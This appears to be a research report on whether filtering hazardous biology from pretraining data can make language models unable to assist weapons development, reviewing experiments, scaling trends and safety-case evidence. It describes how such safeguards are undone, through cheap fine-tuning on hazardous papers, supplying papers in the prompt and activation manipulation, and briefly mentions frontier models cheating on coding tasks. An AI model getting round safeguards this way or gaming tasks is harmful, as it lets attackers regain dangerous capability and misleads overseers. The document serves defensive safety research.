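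Developers publish very little of this for their production models. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed several companies that mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how they judged the results. One of the examples was OpenAI, for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies conceal such details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

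Documents from September 2026 are not much better. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's text data was filtered for quality and safety. It says it may use methods such as keyword rules and classifiers to filter illegal content, but gives no error rates and doesn't say how much it removed. The wording is about as general as in OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, which refers to "rigorous filtering". The training data section of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one sentence on filtering, which mentions deduplication and classification but names no hazardous subject.

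Anthropic judges that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it restricts access and adds safeguards. Its safety argument doesn't depend on the model lacking this capability, and a company in this position doesn't need a detailed filtering record. But a company that wants to use filtering as evidence has to provide one, because nobody outside could construct it from documents like these. Publishing the full keyword list might help people get around the filter, so a developer could reasonably show some of the record only to a reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential.

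### The dispute over process evidence

Safety engineers have argued for decades about how much such a record can prove, even when it is complete. The original problem, as described in *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), is that testing before release can generally show only that software fails no more than about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. By one estimate, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 114,155 years of testing.

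The standards DO-178B, for aircraft software, and IEC 61508, for safety-related systems more generally, set out development activities and require more rigour when a failure would be worse. A developer who complies can claim good grounds for confidence in the software. According to *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, nuclear regulators likewise often took a digital device's compliance with accepted practice to imply adequate safety, before a trend towards explicit claims with evidence for each.

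Weaver, McDermid and Kelly objected to this reasoning in the early 2000s, in *Software Safety Arguments*. They distinguish direct evidence, which shows that the software meets a particular safety goal, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is sound. An analysis of how long a program takes to run is direct evidence that it will respond in time. Proof that the engineers were competent and analysed the version they delivered is backing evidence. They give direct evidence more weight. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, similarly complain that most requirements in such standards relate only indirectly to safety. Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between a good process and a low failure rate.

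Defenders of the standards can point to aviation's excellent safety record. Graydon and Holloway reply that careful developers might be responsible for both the compliance and the safety, and that nobody has measured the correlation properly. Some participants in a workshop they organized thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard. The evidence is too poor to show much about whether the standards work.

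A filtering record is better evidence than compliance with a general standard. Good coding practice, for example, makes many kinds of mistake somewhat less likely, whereas filtering removes the text from which a model would have learned a particular subject. The mechanism is fairly clear, and researchers can check it by training paired models, one with the text and one without. A good record supports a prediction that Model B will do badly on virology questions, but somebody still has to test the model to find out whether it does.

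Most of these critics would keep process evidence. Habli and colleagues want a safety case to include it as a reason to trust the test results, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case also asked for it. Weaver and colleagues recommend at least two independent pieces of evidence for any safety-critical goal, preferably based on different principles. A filtering record and a test of the finished model seem to qualify because only the test involves running the model, but they are less independent if both rely on the same definition of the hazard.

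The table lists the main evidence for each of the five claims about Model B and an example of a defeater.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The definition covers the routes to harm | Expert threat analysis, matched to the definition step by step | The model can combine harmless material into a dangerous skill |
| The filter removed what the definition describes | Miss rates for each language and format; searches of the documents that passed | The test set contains only papers, and the filter misses forum posts |
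| Later training did not put it back | Filtering results for every dataset; a list of the models that wrote training text; logs of reinforcement learning | An unfiltered older model wrote some of the training data |
| The released weights match the record | A hash of the weights; logs linking them to the training run | The developer trained the model further after closing the record |
| Tools and documents do not restore the capability | A list of permitted tools; tests with good sources supplied | The model can troubleshoot an experiment once someone gives it the right paper |

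## Experiments that train the same model with and without hazardous data

Suppose Model B's developer has good evidence for all five claims, and Model B scores 34% on a test of hazardous biology where guessing gives 25%. The score might be low because of the filtering, because Model B is a weak model that would have scored 34% even without the filtering, or because it is bad at multiple-choice questions of any kind.

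To find out whether a model scores low on hazardous tasks because of data filtering, the developer can train two models that are the same except that hazardous material was removed from the training data of one. Small size or short training would lower both models' scores, so a large gap between them probably comes from the filtering.

One model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored 34% on a version of the WMDP-Bio benchmark without the most guessable questions. The same model trained on unfiltered data scored 43%, so the filter explains a drop of about 9 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, scored about 65%, which is 31 points above the filtered model. The rest of that gap probably comes mostly from Llama's much longer training, so comparing only the filtered model and Llama could make the filter's effect look much larger than it is.

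Attempts to restore a capability are also hard to interpret without a twin model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2, a genome model, was not trained on viruses that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes. Another team improved some of its dual-use abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so nobody can say how much of the loss the team reversed.

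The main drawback is the cost of a second training run. Each of O'Brien's full runs took 128 high-end chips about five days, and the compute contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000. Stella Biderman told Fortune that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow. For a frontier model, training a twin with the hazardous data would roughly double the pretraining bill. The twin would also have the dangerous capability, so the developer would have to guard it. A developer is more likely to train pairs of smaller models and argue that the results carry over to the frontier model.

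Comparing the two models shows the effect of a particular filter, which is slightly different from the effect of removing hazardous knowledge. Filters also remove harmless documents, and a model that lost a lot of ordinary biology might do badly on hazardous questions for that reason. Researchers therefore also test both models on harmless subjects.

### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to score every document in a pretraining dataset for harmfulness. They lacked labelled documents to check their classifiers against, so they had a Claude model write some. They used its answers to ordinary science questions as harmless examples and its answers to questions from WMDP, the wider benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio, as harmful ones.

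The researchers tried six scoring methods. They compared all but one, a simple search for hazardous names, by their F1 scores on these documents. F1 combines the share of harmful documents a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best with 0.96, and a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned got 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used the small model and removed every document that scored above a threshold. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents.

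The researchers also tried adding Sonnet, which had been the best classifier, as a second step after the small model. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the documents written by Claude were too unlike real pretraining documents to be a good test of a classifier. A filtering record for the two-step method could have contained excellent error rates, and the developer would have had to train models on both filtered and unfiltered data to learn that the filter didn't work.

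The small model alone worked better. At the threshold the researchers chose, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Performance did not drop significantly in general knowledge, science, code or prose. Mathematics results were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

Anthropic's summary describes this as a 33% reduction relative to the random baseline, although the drop is only 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure comes from counting only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

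(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

This is a reasonable way to measure lost knowledge, since no filter can stop a model from guessing, but it is easy to misread. If a model either knew the answer or picked one of the four options at random, a score of 33.7% would mean that it knew about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% would mean about 8%.

In a safety case, this result could support the claim that the filter reduces hazardous knowledge. If the uncertainties are standard errors, the gap is about five times its own standard error, so chance in the selection of test questions is unlikely to explain it. The result could not support a claim of inability, because about two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. The unfiltered model also knew very little, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the filter would affect a model that knew most of the answers. Chen and colleagues left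 to future work the question of whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

### The Deep Ignorance scores

O'Brien and colleagues got larger effects with their 6.9-billion-parameter models. They first had to correct for guessing, because a model can often answer WMDP-Bio questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the options. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three got right this way, leaving 868. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare the options.

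The table gives results for the unfiltered model and two filtered ones, one with the strict keyword-only filter and one with the milder filter that also used a classifier. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
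|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

By Anthropic's calculation, the stricter filter removed 42% of the above-chance score on multiple choice and the milder filter removed 50%. When the models rated each answer separately, the stricter filter removed all of the above-chance score and the milder one removed 84%. The researchers describe the filtered models as near chance. That is accurate for the separate ratings but generous for multiple choice, where the models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance. Those points might reflect hazardous knowledge, or they might come from general biology and skill at eliminating bad options. A cautious reviewer would assume that at least some of them reflect hazardous knowledge.

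Some differences in the table are probably noise. With 868 questions, each multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the two filters are effectively tied in that column. Scores on the general tests also vary from run to run. The milder filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain at predicting the last word of a passage, and removing virology has no obvious reason to help with that. The drop on hazardous questions is more convincing because all four models, each trained with a different combination of filters, scored between 34% and 37% on multiple choice.

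The researchers also checked whether filtering had only made the model less used to multiple-choice tests. Extra practice on harmless questions raised the scores of both the unfiltered model and the more mildly filtered one by about two points, leaving a gap of about ten points between them.

### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

The researchers compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a method applied after training that teaches the model to scramble its internal processing when it encounters hazardous text. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary tests. Circuit-breaking led to slightly lower scores on multiple choice, while filtering led to slightly lower scores when the models rated each answer separately. An evaluator with only these scores could not have told which model had never learned the material and which had learned it but could no longer use it.

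O'Brien and colleagues further trained both the filtered and the circuit-broken models on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. The circuit-broken models' scores on hazardous knowledge quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is good evidence that the circuit-broken models had kept the knowledge, since they could hardly have learned it from that text.

The researchers then trained the models on up to about 300 million tokens of papers from the hazardous collection. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. The researchers concluded that filtering resists this kind of training more than ten times as well as the best earlier safeguards.

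O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if its score stays below that of the unfiltered model, so a filtered model could learn a great deal and still qualify. They do not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data, but they hope it is enough against attackers who have little of it.

Directly manipulating a filtered model's internal activity was surprisingly effective at raising its multiple-choice scores, but the same attack failed when the model rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the attack mostly made the model better at guessing. Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing worked examples.

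Developers may well want both layers. But an inability argument can't count the circuit-breaking, since training on Wikipedia is enough to remove it.

Results from another pair of models suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from a different team, one trained with toxic and harmful text and the other without it. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. O'Brien's team speculates that this is because a virology fact appears in relatively few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge. If this is right, the virology results are a poor guide to whether filtering could stop a model from scheming.

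### What it costs to reverse the filtering

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, estimated that reversing the safeguard with this attack would cost less than $100. They calculated that one of O'Brien's restoring runs needed about ten hours on a single high-end chip, which comes to about $50 at $5 an hour. They assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model.

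"Reversing" slightly overstates the result, since the filtered models still scored below the same model trained without filtering after the run. A full recovery might cost more, but almost anyone could afford even several times $50.

The low price is consistent with the finding that filtering is far harder to undo than other safeguards, because undoing the others costs almost nothing. The $50 run had about 10,000 training steps. Refusal training and similar measures usually fail within a few hundred steps. At the same rate, 100 steps would cost about 50 cents, and a few hundred would cost a dollar or two. Filtering might therefore multiply the attacker's computing bill by 30 or 100 and still leave it at $50.

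O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They argue that obtaining the data is the more serious obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. This is plausible but uncertain, because the $200,000 also paid for writing test questions and the hazardous papers came from the published literature. But real weapons knowledge may be harder to collect than these fairly harmless stand-ins. In one comparison, documents the filter had removed restored less of the knowledge than the same amount of text from the expert-chosen papers, which suggests that data quality matters.

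In the sample claim about Model B, the attacker has $10,000 and 100 million tokens. Training on that many tokens would cost under $20, so the claim depends almost entirely on the limit on data. The developer would need to explain why an attacker could not get more or better text.

Developers may be able to make such an attack more expensive. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also pushed the model away from such text during pretraining. At one billion parameters, to match the unfiltered model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to O'Brien's models. If it did, the attack would cost about $1,000, which is still modest, and require about 6 billion tokens, about 40 times the length of the whole hazardous collection.

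### Hazardous text in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the model, because a filtered model can use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper from the hazardous collection. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered first without the abstract and then with it in the prompt.

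The filtered models did little better than guessing when they answered from memory, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given the abstract. The researchers think the remaining gap may be because the unfiltered model could combine the text with background knowledge. The filter had removed facts about hazardous biology, but the models could still read a biology abstract, partly because the researchers had taken care to preserve their other abilities.

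This test is easier than real use in two respects. Each abstract contained the answer, whereas a web search may return irrelevant or wrong pages. The questions were also simpler than those an attacker might ask, since finding an answer in an abstract takes much less skill than working out why an experiment failed. The results therefore show that filtered models can use hazardous text, but not how much they could help someone apply it.

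Circuit-breaking helped here as well. Filtered models that also had circuit-breaking did badly even when the answer was in the prompt. However, no combination of defences held up when the researchers both trained the model on hazardous papers and supplied the abstract.

This restricts what a developer can claim about a product with tools. In an invented example whose pattern resembles O'Brien's results, Model B scores 34% from memory and its unfiltered twin scores 43%, but they score 77% and 80% when both can search the web. The developer could still say that Model B's weights contain less hazardous knowledge. But in the form people use, filtering would lower the score by only three points, and a reviewer should give it about that much credit. To support a claim about the deployed system, a developer should therefore compare the paired models with the same tools and documents.

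O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind about his team's defence that an attacker with a search tool could simply read the papers. He now thinks it relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. He argues that an assistant can be useful even to someone who could do the work alone. He knows how to code, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal. His example comes from programming, and laboratory work may be different, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that can find a dozen papers, compare their methods and suggest what to try next.

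He also worries that the 2025 paper was "too rosy" about filtering and that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution. He thinks filtering does keep a model from learning the material but is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can supply what is missing through training or in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* had already shown both weaknesses, so he has mainly changed his view of how much they matter.

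### What multiple-choice questions leave out

Both teams measured hazardous capability with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge related to biological risk, but that the risk may also depend on interpreting images and using tools. For example, someone trying to grow a virus needs to know what to do when the cells die, and a model helping them may have to work this out from a photograph and a vague description.

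Developers who assess real products use other tests too. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a score of 71% on WMDP's chemistry questions, which is typical of frontier models. But Amazon's threshold is whether the model could guide a non-expert through making and using a weapon, and a quiz can't determine that. So Amazon also tested how well the model troubleshoots virology protocols and ran studies with human participants.

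A disagreement in 2026 shows that conclusions about filtering may depend heavily on the choice of test. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided that filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to the explanation. Wei wrote that removing only directly relevant information had fairly small effects on what models could do in these areas. He wrote that broader filtering had mixed results and would probably have worked only if it removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science.

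Kyle O'Brien replied that this was useful to know but came without the details needed to judge it. He asked whether Anthropic had used textbook-style questions or practical tasks designed by experts, whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, and whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. His own team had brought WMDP scores close to chance without a notable loss in ordinary biology.

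Wei and O'Brien could both be right. A small model answering a quiz may need to have seen the particular fact, while a large model helping with an experiment can draw on general biology, reasoning and whatever it finds online. Filtering could then have a large effect on the small model's quiz answers and a small effect on the large model's help. Anthropic has separately warned that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. But Wei gave no figures, and O'Brien's come from small models and multiple-choice questions, so neither has published evidence that would settle the matter.

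A study with human participants could measure what filtering achieves much better than quiz scores do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines uplift as how much a model improves a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, compared with public tools alone. In its design, one group of non-experts plans without the model, another plans with it, and a third plans without it and then revises the plan with its help. A developer with paired models could give some participants the filtered model and others the unfiltered one, give everyone the same web access, and compare their plans. O'Brien's models would not have suited such a study, because the researchers never trained them to hold a conversation.

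## Whether designed inability lasts in larger and later models

Training an unfiltered version of Model B for comparison would cost too much, so the developer will probably train pairs of small models with and without the filter, show that the filter works on them, and argue that it also works on a model a hundred times larger. A year later, the developer will want to reuse this argument to release Model C, which has newer data and stronger reasoning.

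Designed inability might not last in larger or later models. A large model might learn more than a small one from the few hazardous documents that the filter missed, and a later model might infer what the developer left out. Researchers have measured the effect of size up to about five billion parameters, with mostly encouraging results, but they have studied differences between generations much less.

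### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents leaves short passages of unwanted text in the documents it keeps. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages, but a few of them quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model learned some basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for filtering individual tokens.

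The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A small classifier labelled each token in the training data as medical or not. In one version of the method, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the stronger version, a placeholder also replaced those tokens, so the model could not read them either. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. The document filter used for comparison flagged only 18% of the documents, and only about half the tokens in those were medical. It therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left medical passages in documents mostly about other subjects.

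Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. One of them answered a question about how adults get botulism by listing bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Token filtering slightly reduced these models' performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in subjects further from medicine.

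The researchers used loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, to estimate the "compute slowdown" from filtering. This is how many times more computing a filtered model takes to train than an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with medical tokens removed and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

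By a rough calculation, the largest model took about 900 times as much computing as the smallest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown means the largest filtered model was worse at medical text than even the smallest unfiltered one. The exact figure seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model, so it is probably less certain than the general finding. The figure also doesn't measure how much computing an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford retrained the models on medical text, token removal took about 13 times as much text to undo as a leading unlearning method.

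When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But aggressive filtering made the models worse at everything other than medicine at each size they tried, up to 521 million parameters.

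Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer preparing data for its most capable model so far has no stronger model to label it. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier can improve on a weaker classifier's labels, which might help, but they leave open how weak the labeller can be.

### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

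A developer can also accept that some labels will be wrong, and try to control where in the network the model stores what it learns. During training, the model predicts the next token, and the training software calculates how a small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction. Normally the software then adjusts all the parameters. *Gradient Routing*, an early account of this approach, describes discarding some of those adjustments depending on the subject of the text. The whole network helps to predict hazardous text, but the software adjusts only a reserved part, which the developer deletes after training. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. In one model they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, and one of the 32 attention heads, the components that relate words to each other.

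The method can tolerate missing labels because the reserved part of the model, once it has become good at a subject, contributes much of the model's prediction of texts about that subject. Training on those texts therefore adjusts the reserved part more strongly, even when they have no label.

Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The share that leaked into the rest of the network fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.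 This was a favourable test, since Spanish is much easier to tell from English than hazardous virology is from ordinary virology.

They also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared selective masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, selective masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. An attacker needed about 92 million tokens of biology text to fully restore the model's biology ability after selective masking or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and 13 million after an unlearning method. Selective masking lowered general performance by as much as wasting 5% of the training compute would.

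Roland and colleagues call their removable modules gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each module adds neurons to every layer of the network. While the model trains on general text, the researchers occasionally switch on a module at random, so that the rest of the network works with or without it.

The results are compute ratios. A ratio of 1 means a model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a field's GRAM module left an average ratio of 0.54 for that field, compared with 0.53 for filtering. Brief retraining on the field raised these ratios to 0.63 and 0.58. The ratio on general text was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with filtering.

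Filtering was more effective than GRAM only when the labels were good. With half the labels missing, filtering left a ratio of 0.85 and GRAM left 0.60. However, the researchers deleted those labels at random, whereas a real classifier might miss every document of a certain kind.

Updates from the sensitive text can be restricted to the relevant module, but in the 800-million-parameter model Roland and colleagues also let the general parameters learn from about half of that text. This improves general performance but weakens the separation. In a small experiment on story topics, the ratio for removed topics rose from 0.69 when the general parameters never learned from them to 0.89 when they always did. The developer of a model trained on such a mixture could not claim that the remaining parameters had never learned from hazardous text. It could claim only that little of what they learned survived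 the deletion, which is a claim about the finished model and would have to be supported with measurements.

GRAM's main attraction is that one training run produces versions with and without each capability. Four modules, each on or off, give 16 versions, and filtering would need 16 training runs to match them. A developer could also compare the reduced version with the full one. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether post-training would preserve the separation.

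### The gap widens with size

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The table gives the average compute ratio for the removed fields at three of those sizes, before and after retraining on about half a million tokens from each field. The figures for 5 billion parameters come from single runs.

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after retraining | GRAM, after retraining |
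|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Larger models therefore fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts, as they did in Rathi and Radford's experiments. *Under the Influence* (2026) found a similar pattern for grammar. As the training budget grew, models became more accurate on four grammatical phenomena, and removing the relevant text reduced their accuracy by more.

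The averages in the table hide large differences between fields. These runs removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialist code. They kept virology, although Roland and colleagues describe the trend as one for virology in their online summary. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Even without its cybersecurity module, the model predicted cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model three-quarters of the way through training, presumably because it had learned most of what it needed from general text and code.

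The last two columns also make the larger models look better than they should. Half a million tokens is about a fifth of the text on each field that the smallest unfiltered model was trained on, but only about 0.2% of what the largest was trained on. An attacker working on the large model would have no reason to stop at half a million tokens.

A more serious problem for a safety case is that all of these figures are relative, comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The unfiltered model improves as it grows, and Roland and colleagues say their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

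Suppose, for example, that a filtered model needs a 100-fold increase in computing to make the same improvement in virology that an unfiltered model would make with a 10-fold increase.

| Computing spent on the filtered model | Computing an unfiltered model needs to match its virology | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 100 units | 10-fold |
| 100,000 units | 1,000 units | 100-fold |

The big filtered model has as much virology knowledge as a small unfiltered model trained with 1,000 units, so if that small model was dangerous, the big filtered one is too. This is true even though the slowdown is ten times larger for the big model, which makes filtering appear to work much better.

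Rathi and Radford found that loss falls roughly as a power of training compute C, and that the power is smaller for filtered models on the removed subject. If loss on that subject falls as C^−a without filtering and C^−b with it, the unfiltered compute needed to match a filtered model grows as C^(b/a), and the slowdown grows as C^(1 − b/a). The example sets b at half of a, but both quantities rise with C whenever b is between zero and a.

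In the GRAM study, the smallest models trained on about 1 billion tokens and the largest on about 100 billion. On average, the smallest filtered model predicted the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model of the same size trained on about 0.64 billion tokens of the full mixture. For the largest filtered model, the equivalent was about 42 billion tokens. The largest filtered model was further behind its unfiltered counterpart than the smallest was, but it had the equivalent of 65 times as much training as the smallest, in a network 100 times larger.

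An attacker needs a certain amount of help to carry out an attack, regardless of how much more an unfiltered model would have given. A developer can use these trends to argue that a filter that worked on small pairs of filtered and unfiltered models will probably have at least as large a relative effect on a somewhat bigger model, but not that the bigger model will stay below a danger threshold.

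Applying the trends to a frontier model also means extrapolating far beyond the models tested. The largest GRAM model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, while GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to OpenAI's public training summary. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in the training data. The number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, and Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models will need more accurate filters. Ordinary documents that a filter misses may not affect a model in the same way as documents written to manipulate it, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that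 a model's size will make up for a filter's mistakes.

Small models may also lack the skill in question entirely. Rathi and Radford tried their medical exams on models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters, but even the unfiltered ones scored too low for a comparison with the filtered ones to show anything. A test of laboratory troubleshooting would have the same problem with any pair of models too small to do it. Loss is easier to measure at small sizes, but nobody knows how high a model's loss on virology text has to be before the model is useless to an attacker.

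### What changes between generations

Even if the filter works on Model B, several things will be different by the time the developer trains Model C.

Later models will be trained on newer data. Scientists coin new terms and people discuss old hazards on new websites, so an unchanged filter can become less accurate. The studies of token filtering, selective masking and GRAM each used fixed datasets, and none tested an old filter on later text. Rathi and Radford's experiment with flipped labels suggests that a modest loss of accuracy could matter a great deal.

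Model C might also start from the weights of an older model. If that model was trained on unfiltered data, filtering only the new data would be much less effective. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that leaving the data unfiltered for the first 40% of training made filtering about ten times less effective.

Some of the new data will probably be synthetic, written by older models that may know the hazardous material. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues trained some of their small models on synthetic children's stories, but neither team tested whether an older model's knowledge of a removed subject can reach a new model through text on other subjects. The closest evidence concerns behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of frontier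 models doing coding tasks, including some records of cheating. They used routing to confine the cheating to certain parameters, then deleted them. The resulting model never cheated, even with prompts meant to encourage it, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered records.

This suggests that a model can learn from an older model's work without picking up one of its bad habits. It is little evidence that the same holds for facts, since a hazardous fact might take up one sentence of an otherwise ordinary answer. A safer approach might be to use a teacher that lacks the hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford cite work in which a new model trained to imitate an unlearned one matched a model trained only on harmless data. With GRAM, a developer could switch off the hazardous modules before generating any training text.

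Model C will probably be able to read more text at once and use more tools. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can answer questions from a hazardous abstract in its prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness. Neither team measured whether larger filtered models make better use of such text, but they probably do, since larger models are generally better at reading comprehension.

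In an online discussion of GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argue that removing the knowledge would still help. An attacker would have to supply a lot of virology, which takes computing power, and a company that keeps its weights private could notice the material and intervene. Rathi and Radford similarly expect that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give a monitoring system more to detect. These are good reasons to filter the data, but monitoring is a control, so it cannot support an inability claim.

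Stronger reasoning is the hardest change to assess. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model made to forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can easily deduce the missing fact. According to *REDaCT* (2026), unlearning should prevent reasoning models from revealing the forgotten information or reconstructing it while they think.

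Both works concern unlearning, but a model could make the deduction about Mount Fuji just as well if a filter had removed the fact. Model C might similarly be able to reconstruct dangerous virology from the ordinary biology left in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* found that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring facts from scattered hints. Jerry Wei said, without giving figures, that narrow filtering had little effect at Anthropic, which would make sense if capable models can fill the gaps. The experiments on token filtering, selective masking and GRAM did not test for this. They used small models, none of which had the extensive training in step-by-step reasoning that current frontier models get.

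Better reasoning alone may not make up for missing knowledge. Some laboratory knowledge comes from trial and error, and a model may not be able to deduce which of several plausible methods works. A claim of inability carried over from an earlier model would be more convincing for such knowledge than for conclusions that follow from textbook biology.

### What a successor's safety case can reuse

Model C's developer can reuse most of the methods from Model B's safety case, but few of the results.

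| Part of the case | What the developer can reuse | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard definition | The list of routes to harm | Expert review of what a better reasoner could infer |
| Filter | The software, as a starting point | Error rates on the new data; new small pairs |
| Data record | Entries for datasets that have not changed | Entries for new data and for the models that wrote any of it |
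| Removable modules | The design | Deletion of the module from Model C, and tests of what remains |
| Claims about tools | The method of testing | Tests with Model C's own tools and context length |
| Test scores and recovery cost | Test questions that are still hard enough | All of the results |

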